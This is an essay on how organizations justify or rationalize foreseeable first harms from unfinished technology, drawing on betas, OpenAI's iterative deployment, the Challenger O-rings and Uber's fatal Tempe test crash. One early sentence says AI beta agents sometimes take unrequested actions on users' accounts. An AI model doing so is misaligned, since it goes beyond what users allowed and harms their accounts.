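# How organizations rationalize expected first failures in public beta deployments

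## What an expected first failure is

An expected first failure is a harm whose kind an organization foresees before releasing a technology, though not its time, place or victim. Companies and research sponsors often release unfinished technology gradually, and many of them know that somebody will probably get hurt. For example, a company might plan to run driverless cars on public roads for 500 million miles. Its engineers have good grounds for thinking the cars safer than human drivers. They also know that cars kill people at some rate per mile, and that over so many miles a death is more likely than not, but they can't predict who will die, where or when.

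Large organizations of every type face something similar. The philosophers Helmreich and Pritchard (2021), in *Against the Odds*, call them "aggregative agents", actors who operate at such a scale that even a very unlikely injury is sure to happen to someone. Airlines, hospitals and ambulance services all qualify, and few people think they should be closed. The makers of unfinished products, however, could wait to release them. When they go ahead, they give reasons, sometimes in advance and sometimes only after the harm, and some of those reasons are much better than others.

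Most of the cases here come from three fields. Developers of self-driving cars test unfinished software in ordinary traffic. An employee, called the vehicle operator or safety driver, sits in the car to take over when the software fails. One was on board when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Drug companies give new compounds to people before anyone knows whether they work or how much harm they do. These trials run in phases, usually starting with small groups, and regulators and ethics committees oversee them. AI developers offer chatbots and software agents to the public as "previews" or "betas" while they are still finding out how the systems behave. The harms range from bad advice to unrequested actions on a user's accounts.

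The people who bear the risk differ by field. Users have at least chosen the product, trial participants have signed a consent form, and employees such as the vehicle operator accept the danger as part of their job. Bystanders neither use the product nor work on it. They are rare in drug trials but make up almost everyone on a public road.

### Rollouts, betas and iterative deployment

In a staged rollout, an organization releases to a small group or area first, then widens the release in steps as results come in. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* describes one example, for developers who publish through its app store. The developer chooses what percentage of users will get the update, and those users are selected at random. The developer can raise the percentage manually if nothing goes wrong, or halt the rollout if something does. Halting keeps the update from reaching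 more users, but those who already have it stay on it. Google does not notify users that they are in the early group.

Engineers who run large online services call this practice canarying, after the birds miners used to detect gas. They send a small part of the traffic to the new version for a limited time, compare it with the rest, and then continue or roll back. This limits how many people encounter a defect before someone notices it. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If 5% of the traffic goes to that version, the failure rate across the whole service is only 1%, though it is still 20% for the people in the 5%. An early group that is too small, or a test that is too short, will not show how the change behaves in general use. The Google engineers accept that "some defects will reach production" whatever they do beforehand, since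 no test environment quite matches real use.

A public beta, or preview, is a product that its maker offers to the public and labels as unfinished. That label distinguishes it from a staged rollout, which doesn't need one. A beta can also be open to everyone at once.

The labels have no fixed meaning. Google Cloud (2014) found "preview" confusing and replaced it with "alpha" and "beta". Six years later, it dropped both and went back to "preview" (Google Cloud, *And then there were two*, 2020). Under its published definitions, Google Cloud promises neither uptime nor technical support for previews and, unless it states otherwise, intends them only for test environments. A typical preview lasts about six months. But Gmail kept its beta label until July 2009, when it was already in very wide use.

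A finished launch, which software companies call general availability, differs from a beta in what the maker vouches for. Google Cloud describes generally available products as "ready for production use" and backs them, where applicable, with a service agreement, though they may still contain defects.

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive systems to the public in order to learn from real use and make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out its case for the policy in a March 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*. If very powerful AI arrives in one sudden jump, the company reasoned, developers should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its text generator GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the present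 one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI also aimed to let society adapt gradually and to get the benefits to people. It said it might restrict a system to trusted users or a constrained setting if the risks became unacceptable even relative to the benefits.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the post tilts the burden of proof, favoring a model's release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has kept the policy and reaffirmed it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after limited internal use of a model revealed failures that its pre-release tests had missed.

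One product can fit several of these descriptions. A developer might release a chatbot to 5% of subscribers first, label it a "preview", and make it part of a series released for learning. The rollout determines how many people get the product at each step, the developer uses the label to show what it is willing to promise, and learning is its reason for the release.

### What the organization foresees

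An organization can foresee that a kind of harm will occur, or it can foresee a specific instance of it. Helmreich and Pritchard imagine a truck driver who drives carefully every day and knows that over a long career he will injure someone. Nobody blames him for setting out each day. But when a pedestrian appears in front of the truck and does not move, the driver foresees an injury to this person within seconds, and he has to brake and swerve.

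The two philosophers use the example to derive a test of care they call the effortful stance. People who impose a risk meet it if they are disposed to make sure either that they can reasonably expect to harm nobody or that they are taking steps to remove whatever makes that expectation unreasonable. Companies seldom move from general to particular knowledge as abruptly as a driver who sees a pedestrian in the road. A fleet operator knows at first only that some pedestrian somewhere is at risk, then learns from its logs that its cars keep failing to detect people at one unlit crossing. There is still no identifiable victim, but the operator now has a specific problem to act on.

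Foreseeing a harm also differs from intending it. Under the principle of double effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* formulates it, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Helmreich and Pritchard imagine a bus company, Breakout, whose brakes fail in one rare combination of temperature, air pressure and humidity. The danger can affect at most one ride in 10,000 in a given year, and safer brakes would cost the company nearly half its profits. Breakout then buys a car service with reliable brakes and works out that occasional bus accidents send customers there. It keeps the buses running and hopes for crashes. Passengers face the same odds as before, so no one could tell from the odds alone that the company now wants accidents.

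This line is less clear in testing than in the bus company's case. A company that releases a product to find out how it fails does, in a sense, want failures, but it doesn't need injuries. A near miss that the vehicle operator catches can provide much the same information as a collision, so the company has good reason to pay for measures that turn collisions into near misses.

It also matters whether the harm comes from a known defect that the organization has left unfixed or from the residual risk of a sound system. Flakeout, the philosophers' other bus company, has the same brakes and no car service. Its researchers report a way to replace the brakes at no cost, but the board refuses to hear them. Nobody at Flakeout wants a crash, and no one has established that the new brakes would work, but Helmreich and Pritchard still call the company indifferent to whether it harms people. Their painkiller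 manufacturer, by contrast, makes a drug that does its job but will kill a tiny, predictable share of patients through a chance reaction. They allow that selling it may be permissible, because it is sometimes morally acceptable to harm a few people in order to benefit many more.

A residual risk can become a known defect during a rollout. A brake fault that a serious search has missed is part of the residual risk. After the first incident report, it is a known defect, and a second crash from the same cause is much harder to defend than the first.

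### How likely a first failure is

Let r be the rate of harm per unit of use, for instance deaths per mile, and N the number of units the organization plans. The expected number of harms is

λ = rN.

If every unit carries the same small risk and the units are independent of each other, the chance of getting through all N without a single harm is (1 − r)^N, which is very close to e^(−λ). The chance of at least one harm is therefore

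1 − e^(−λ).

Suppose the driverless fleet kills 0.15 people per 100 million miles. Over 500 million miles, the expected number of deaths, λ, is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, and the chance of at least one death is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes death rates for ordinary traffic. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) estimates that 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate for all of 2025 at 1.10. The last column below gives the distance at which the chance of at least one death reaches 50%.

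| Deaths per 100 million miles | Expected deaths in 500 million miles | Chance of at least one | Miles to an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (imagined fleet) | 0.75 | 53% | 462 million |
| 1.02 (US traffic, first half of 2026) | 5.1 | 99.4% | 68 million |
| 1.10 (US traffic, 2025) | 5.5 | 99.6% | 63 million |

The human rate is a rough benchmark because it averages over very different roads, though it rightly includes pedestrians and other people outside vehicles. NHTSA's 2025 state estimates range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a company can make its fleet look better or worse by choosing which rate to compare it with. The assumption of independence is also questionable, because every car in a fleet may run the same software, and one bad update can endanger them all at once.

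The imagined fleet will more likely than not kill someone, even though its death rate is about a seventh of the human rate. If its miles replace human driving one for one, the plan saves four or five lives, so the forecast of a death is not enough to condemn a release. Test cars that drive around empty don't replace human driving, however, so they add to the existing risk.

A good overall rate does not excuse a failure either. Helmreich and Pritchard give the example of a train conductor who calculates that a ten-minute nap on the emptiest stretch of track makes him safer overall, because he is less drowsy afterwards. Even if he is right, he is negligent if the train kills someone while he sleeps, and the victim's family will not care about his average. They use the example to answer the view that due care is simply the right balance of costs and benefits, whatever a person's motives, just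 as a dentist who enjoys causing pain may do flawless work. The example is probably persuasive partly because the conductor had other options, such as stopping the train first. We can also ask of a company with a good overall rate what else it could have done and whether it tried.

Whether a harm counts as expected depends on N as much as on r. Helmreich and Pritchard give their truck driver a 2% chance of injuring someone, without specifying a period, and treat an injury within ten years as virtually guaranteed. At 2% per day, he would injure someone every fifty days on average, but at 2% per year, his chance of injuring anyone within ten years is only about 18%.

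Organizations can make the same mistake when they call an early death an unavoidable result of scale. At the US rate for early 2026, a fleet has a 2% chance of killing someone in its first two million miles, and at the imagined fleet's rate the chance is 0.3%. Before release, r is only an estimate, and a death that early is a reason to suspect the estimate was too low.

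## Telling a justification from a rationalization

An organization whose product has hurt someone nearly always has an explanation. A spokesperson might say that the old technology hurts more people, or that the company had warned everybody. Such a statement can be true even if it played no part in the decision to release the product.

A justification is a reason that, if true, would make the release acceptable, and that limits what the organization may do. A rationalization makes a choice look acceptable but did not guide or limit that choice. Suppose a company says it must test its cars downtown because only downtown streets contain the rare events its software has to handle. If the company is acting on that reason, its planners will send cars where those events happen, study the results, and leave the streets where they have stopped learning anything. If the cars circle the same easy blocks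 to add miles for an investor presentation, the stated reason is a rationalization, even if it is true.

In everyday speech, accusing someone of rationalizing is close to accusing them of lying. Social scientists use the word less harshly. People who rationalize often convince themselves before they convince anyone else. *Business as usual*, a 2004 review by the management scholars Vikas Anand, Blake Ashforth and Mahendra Joshi, defines rationalizations as mental strategies that let employees, and the people around them, see corrupt acts as justified. The review grew out of scandals such as Enron's, in which many of the people who went along with fraud were charitable, well-regarded parents. "They are not intentionally evil," Anand said in the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*.

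### Excuses that come before the act

The standard list of such excuses began with teenagers. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, asked why juvenile delinquents break rules that they seem to believe in. Many delinquents felt guilty, admired honest people and refused to steal from friends, so they hadn't simply rejected conventional morality. The two sociologists proposed that delinquents stretch the exceptions the law already recognizes, such as self-defense, until these cover what they want to do. They described five ways of doing this and gave each a slogan:

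- Denial of responsibility ("I didn't mean it"), which includes blaming bad parents or a bad neighborhood.
- Denial of injury ("I didn't really hurt anybody"), as when a car thief talks of borrowing.
- Denial of the victim ("They had it coming to them").
- Condemnation of the condemners ("Everybody's picking on me").
- Appeal to higher loyalties ("I didn't do it for myself").

Sykes and Matza noticed a second form of denial of the victim, in which offenders feel less restraint when the victim is absent, unknown or "a vague abstraction". This form matters more for product releases because, before a release, the person whom the product will hurt is all three.

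Ashforth and Anand applied the scheme to companies in their 2003 paper *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*. They kept the three denials and the appeal to higher loyalties, and grouped attacks on critics and comparisons with somebody worse under "social weighting". They also described balancing the ledger, in which people treat their past good work as offsetting a wrong. In their account, rationalization works together with institutionalization, which makes the act routine, and socialization, which teaches it to newcomers. Ashforth observes, in a line that organism.earth reproduces, that once a corrupt decision turns out well and enters the organization's memory, people will probably use it again. Jenkins and Delbridge later extended the model to a company whose employees accepted lying as an ordinary part of the job.

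In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura collected euphemisms, including the nuclear industry's "energetic disassembly" for an explosion and "normal aberration" for a reactor accident. He cited an experiment by Diener and colleagues in which people behaved more cruelly when the experimenters gave assaults a sanitized name. He also described advantageous comparison, which makes a harmful act look good by setting it beside something worse. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement* gives a commercial example: "My product kills people, but not as many as cigarettes do."

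Bandura called the arithmetic behind such comparisons "slippery", though he did not think all of them were false. Someone who defends a harm by its benefits has to judge that milder options would fail and that the harm will prevent more suffering than it causes. Both judgments are forecasts, and people who already prefer the harmful option tend to exaggerate the threat it is supposed to counter.

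These lists don't show whether an excuse is valid, and Sykes and Matza said that validity was not their concern. A driver who reports that the brakes failed without warning is denying responsibility, and may be right. All these writers also started from acts that most people already consider wrong, such as theft, fraud and atrocities, whereas releasing an unfinished product may be defensible. So if a company's explanation resembles one of these excuses, that is only a reason to check it.

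### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

An organization can also gradually come to accept a danger without anyone consciously making excuses. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Her main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. On that cold morning, the seals in one joint failed and hot gas burned through.

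Vaughan began the project looking for misconduct, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). She worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, about 2,500 pages of public testimony, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. In the thirteenth month, she examined the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that each action had followed NASA's rules. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Engineers had repeatedly found a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each acceptance then became the standard for the next review.

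The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published measurements of the damage to the rings that sealed the booster joints. The designers had expected hot gas never to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, and nobody raised it at the top-level review for the third flight. After the tenth flight, in February 1984, engineers found erosion in two joints. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. In its problem report, NASA therefore treated further erosion as possible and "not a constraint to future launches". It now accepted damage that the design had ruled out, with a margin of about 5% between the calculated maximum and the erosion tested.

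The fifteenth flight, in January 1985, launched with its seals at 53°F, the coldest so far, and hot gas got past the primary ring in two of the main joints. Thiokol told NASA that cold had made this more likely and might do so again, but judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". In April, on the seventeenth flight, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed, so only the backup ring held. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a "launch constraint" that July but waived it for every later flight.

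NASA attributed the 0.171 inches to a weak leak test that had let a bad ring through, and it had already begun testing at higher pressure. But the tests blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

Vaughan's later chapter, *System Effects*, explains why such signs alarmed so few people. Some were mixed, because clean flights often followed a damaged one. Others looked like freak events. Once damage was frequent, engineers took it as proof that the joint was behaving as predicted. As Vaughan told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they could inspect the rings only after a flight. Every launch was therefore also a test, and every safe return seemed to confirm the last decision. Reviewers at the top saw little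 of the detail, because thick packets of charts and day-long arguments had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the final review.

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if each flight had carried a 12% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.88^24, or about 5%.

Vaughan concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) compares her book with a harsher account, the 2009 memoir of Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who was at the launch site. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F. Mulloy replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" A senior Thiokol executive then told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering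 hat and put on your management hat", and the executives overruled their engineers. NASA was considering a second supplier at the time and had delayed a large contract. Together, these could have cost Thiokol over a billion dollars. Understanding Society concludes that executives on both sides put business ahead of safety.

The data available that night supported the engineers more strongly than anyone showed. The managers looked only at flights with damage, which included both warm and cool launches. When the Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights, it counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300.

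Vaughan's account is most convincing for the early years, when engineers and managers accepted the erosion together. It fits the last months less well. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal expert, warned in a memo of a "catastrophe". Vaughan argues that insiders would have read the word as an official category, which NASA applied to more than 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not bureaucratic language. Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, thought the company should stop shipping motors, though he admitted that he had not told the right people.

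Blaming a culture can also let everyone in it deny responsibility. Vaughan's best evidence that the organization mattered is that NASA failed again in 2003, when it lost the shuttle Columbia to falling foam, another long-tolerated defect. The official investigation found much the same causes, but Vaughan worked on it, so it isn't fully independent support. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found the concept in use across several high-risk industries but called their framework preliminary.

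### Six explanations for an early harm

Companies that release unfinished products tend to give the same few explanations when someone gets hurt. Each resembles one of the excuses above, but some version of it could justify a release.

| Explanation | Nearest category | What would make it a justification |
|---|---|---|
| "It teaches us" | Appeal to higher loyalties | The company names the question, shows that safer tests cannot answer it, and exposes no more people than it needs to |
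| "The old way kills more" | Advantageous comparison; balancing the ledger | The comparison is like for like, the product really replaces the old way, and no safer version is within reach |
| "It was bound to happen" | Denial of responsibility | The company estimated the risk beforehand, and the harm fits the estimate and did not come from a known defect |
| "We said it was unfinished" | Euphemistic label | The label goes with real limits on who can use the product or what it can do |
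| "We warned the user" (or operator) | Denial of the victim; denial of responsibility | The warning was specific, and the person could act on it or refuse the risk |
| "Rivals would do it anyway" | Social weighting; denial of responsibility | Holding back would not reduce the harm, and the company supports a rule that would bind everyone |

People who say a particular harm was bound to happen usually confuse it with the fact that some harm was bound to happen. A large hospital can predict that a few patients a year will die under anesthesia, but that prediction does not explain the death of a patient whose oxygen line nobody connected.

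Comparing a new system with the one it replaces can be a sound justification, and for driverless cars it may turn out to be the strongest one. The comparison goes wrong when a company uses the lives its system saves to excuse the deaths its carelessness causes. A company with a good average safety record is still responsible for those deaths, just as a train conductor who naps on the job is responsible for the harm that results.

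Learning is a good reason to release a beta, even if the company also makes money from it, as long as someone designed the release around what the company wants to learn. Similarly, a "beta" label can mark a real limit on use, as when Google Cloud intends its previews for test environments, but a company can also put the label on a product that anyone may use for anything. Bystanders usually haven't seen the label or any warning.

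Two companies can each use the argument from rivals about the other. Both may be right, and the public still ends up with two dangerous products. Even at its best, the argument only supports releasing something safer than the rival's version, not something equally careless.

### Four tests

One useful check is whether the organization gave its reason before the harm. A reason that first appeared in a press statement afterwards probably did not guide the release. An earlier reason is only weak evidence of a real justification, though. Sykes and Matza argued that excuses often come before the act and make it possible, and NASA had written down its procedure for accepting risks before the shuttle first flew. An early statement is useful mainly because outsiders can later hold the organization to it.

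It also helps to ask what evidence would count against the reason. Uber adopted "We do the right thing. Period." as a company norm a few months before its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and no particular evidence could contradict that norm. A numerical maximum is better, but only if people have agreed what to do when a result exceeds it. NASA had a maximum of 0.090 inches for O-ring erosion. When a ring lost 0.171 inches, managers explained why that joint was a special case and continued shuttle flights.

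A real justification should also limit how many people are exposed, or trigger a stop. A rule's name can mislead people about whether it does either. NASA's "launch constraint" only required managers to discuss the problem again before each flight, though its name suggests a ban on launching. When Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that managers had to "address" the problem, the chairman asked whether he meant "think about it". He meant that they had to present data at a review, and no review stopped a flight.

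A company could do better by using its forecast to decide in advance when to halt the fleet. The imagined fleet discussed earlier has a forecast of 0.15 deaths per 100 million miles. If the forecast is right, the chance of a death in the first 34 million miles is only 5%, so the company could promise to halt the fleet if anyone dies before then. This promise would be useful, but it would often fail to detect a dangerous fleet. A fleet as deadly as US traffic was in 2025, at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, would still have about a 69% chance of covering 34 million miles without killing anyone. The company would therefore also need limits on near misses and minor injuries, which happen sooner and more often.

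The last test is whether the organization would accept the same reason from a competitor. If a rival's car killed someone and the rival's spokesperson said that progress has a price, executives who would find this outrageous should not say it themselves. Bandura noticed the same double standard in war, where each side excuses its own acts but calls similar acts by its enemy barbaric. The test fails when a whole industry shares a blind spot. Ebeling told the commission that the entire solid-rocket industry had a more relaxed attitude to O-rings than he did, so a competitor of Thiokol's might well have accepted its reasoning. It is then better to imagine explaining the reason to somebody who lives beside the test route.

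People may sincerely believe a reason that fails these tests. Most of the people who accepted the O-ring damage thought they were doing careful engineering, including some whose job was to find this kind of danger. Failing the tests shows that the reason doesn't limit what anyone decides, and the organization can fix that without first deciding who is to blame.

### Is candor about harm enough?

Someone might object that this kind of scrutiny punishes honesty, because a company that truthfully admits its product will eventually hurt people looks worse than one that falsely promises perfect safety. When a Waymo executive speaks of a serious crash as a matter of "when", she at least lets the public debate the risk.

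The objection is right that no large fleet or drug program can guarantee zero harm. An organization that has promised zero harm has a motive to hide its first incident. Its employees also find it hard to plan for an accident that the company has publicly ruled out.

But NASA was candid too, at least internally. Its engineers put the words "acceptable risk" on charts for parts throughout the shuttle. According to Vaughan, "risk" and "catastrophe" lost their force through routine use, and engineers who were really worried told each other about having "a bad day" instead. A company that keeps saying someone will die could make its warning less effective in the same way. And when someone does die, the company can use its earlier admission as an excuse.

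Candor about risk is more useful when it is specific. "We expect fewer than two serious injuries in the first ten million miles, and we will stop if there are more" is just as honest about the danger as "Someone will eventually get hurt," but it also commits the company to a limit and gives its own engineers grounds to stop the cars.

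## Uber's Tempe tests and the safeguards it removed

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had no formal safety plan when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of March 18, 2018. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV with sensors and software added by Uber, was driving itself at about 45 mph. The vehicle operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down toward her phone.

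The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its investigators used the car's sensor logs, video from inside and outside the car, and records from a streaming service. The agency's fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

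### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner). Its software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects in its class and from its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally follow the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the tracking history and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

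| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
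| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; plan to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognized, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software treated Herzberg as stationary after each change of label. When a label lasted a little longer, it treated her as traveling along the left lane with the traffic. It never predicted that she would walk across. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

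According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could sometimes predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk. To do so, it had to consistently classify the person as a pedestrian and use their observed speed, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Uber knew that its test cars would encounter jaywalkers. It trained operators for them on a closed course, using motorized dummies, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the final report that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75% in the dark. The software was therefore weakest in the conditions in which most pedestrians die, and this was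 a known defect rather than a risk that would remain even in a sound system.

Herzberg's own conduct also contributed. She crossed in front of an approaching car, past signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet away, and her blood contained enough methamphetamine to suggest that her judgment was impaired. But a car that drives itself in a city has to cope with people who cross unsafely, and the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

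### Two braking systems and two decisions

The car had two systems that could brake in an emergency, one built in by Volvo and the other part of Uber's driving software. Uber turned off Volvo's system and restricted its own, for different reasons. Fortune (2018) reported in May that the car's automatic braking system "was disabled", which doesn't distinguish between the two.

Volvo's system, City Safety, warned the driver of a coming collision and braked if the driver did nothing. Uber used access provided by Volvo to make it shut off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

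Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with City Safety switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. The car was also traveling close to 43 mph, the upper limit for City Safety's pedestrian detection. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and its standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

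Uber's software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take harder braking than that, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. It then held back planned braking for one second, a delay called action suppression. In that second the software could check whether the danger was real, or the operator could take over, though she got no audible warning that the delay had begun. If the danger remained, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if hard braking would have made the crash less severe.

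Uber said it added the delay because it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there. This worry was reasonable, because braking for no visible reason makes a rear-end crash more likely. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB did not report how many of those crashes began that way. The agency accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in unfinished software, but it objected to combining the delay with programming the car not to brake when a crash was already unavoidable.

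The confusion about "disabled" braking goes back to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking was "not enabled" while the software was driving and said that the system was not designed to alert the operator. By 2019 investigators had established that the software could brake hard after the delay if this would avoid a collision, and that it did sound an alert, though only 0.2 seconds before impact. They also revised the time when the system recognized the emergency from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact and corrected the threshold for emergency braking from 6.5 to 7 m/s². The early report described the crossing point as not directly lit, but investigators later found the streetlights bright enough for an operator to see Herzberg.

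A rough calculation gives an idea of what the withheld braking could have done. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was traveling at 43 mph, or 19.2 meters per second, and had about 22 meters left. It covered about 19 of them during the delay. If a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its final speed v follows from its starting speed v₀:

v² = v₀² − 2ad.

If the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 7.8 meters per second, or 17 mph (v² = 19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22 ≈ 61). At that speed it would have carried a fifth of the energy it had at 39 mph.

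This sum ignores the time brakes take to respond. It also ignores Uber's limit on jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, which makes a large difference:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| 7 m/s² with the jerk limit of March 2018 (5 m/s³) | 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² with the limit Uber adopted later (20 m/s³) | 23 mph |
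| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| The hardest braking police measured on that road (0.92 g), at once | Stops just short |

The car was already slowing gently for a planned turn, and accounting for that would lower the 35 mph to about 30 and the 23 mph by a mile or two per hour. Even so, removing the one-second delay alone would have made no difference, because the software could not have avoided the collision within its limits and so would still not have braked hard. Uber would also have had to allow braking to soften a crash, and to let that braking build up faster.

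### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual it did. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, this co-pilot also called out road signs, helped with navigation and kept in touch with the base.

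In September and October 2017, Uber merged the jobs of watching the road and taking notes. Vasquez, who had begun her training in the passenger seat, switched to working alone on October 25. Uber told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it use more test vehicles. It added that a new dashboard tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs.

With the tablet, Uber no longer needed a second person to take notes, but that doesn't explain why one person was enough to watch the road. The change left less attention for the road, because the remaining operator had to look away from it to use the tablet. The NTSB also thought that a companion reminds the operator of her responsibilities, and Vasquez seems unlikely to have watched television beside a colleague.

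It is also not clear that Uber was short of operators in Tempe. It had 254 of them for 40 cars, divided into ten teams, and three teams were on duty at the time of the crash, according to the shift schedule. If the teams were of equal size, that was about 76 people, nearly enough to put two in every car before allowing for breaks and absences. Needing fewer operators per car mattered more if Uber wanted to add cars without hiring, which fits the reason it gave.

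The NTSB drew on decades of research into automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control rooms, air traffic control and aircraft crashes, and the NTSB had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. In *The Psychology of Vigilance* (1982), Davies and Parasuraman reported that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. An operator therefore becomes a less reliable safeguard as a self-driving system improves. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his prepared testimony to a Senate committee, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) wrote that drivers "do not perform well on tasks requiring passive vigilance".

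Vasquez had ridden this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the center console. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue about 23 minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its data showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes.

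Complacency only partly explains this. Vasquez chose to put on a television show, and Uber had taught her that she was not allowed to use a phone at the wheel. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking, which would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. But Uber had asked Vasquez to stay attentive for hours at a time, in a car that she almost never had to correct, with nobody checking on her.

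Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would fail at this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule. Its policy called for firing them all, but it fired nine and retrained the other nine. It caught them on video from cameras facing the driver's seat. Supervisors rarely checked that video unless someone had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's video before the crash. She had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

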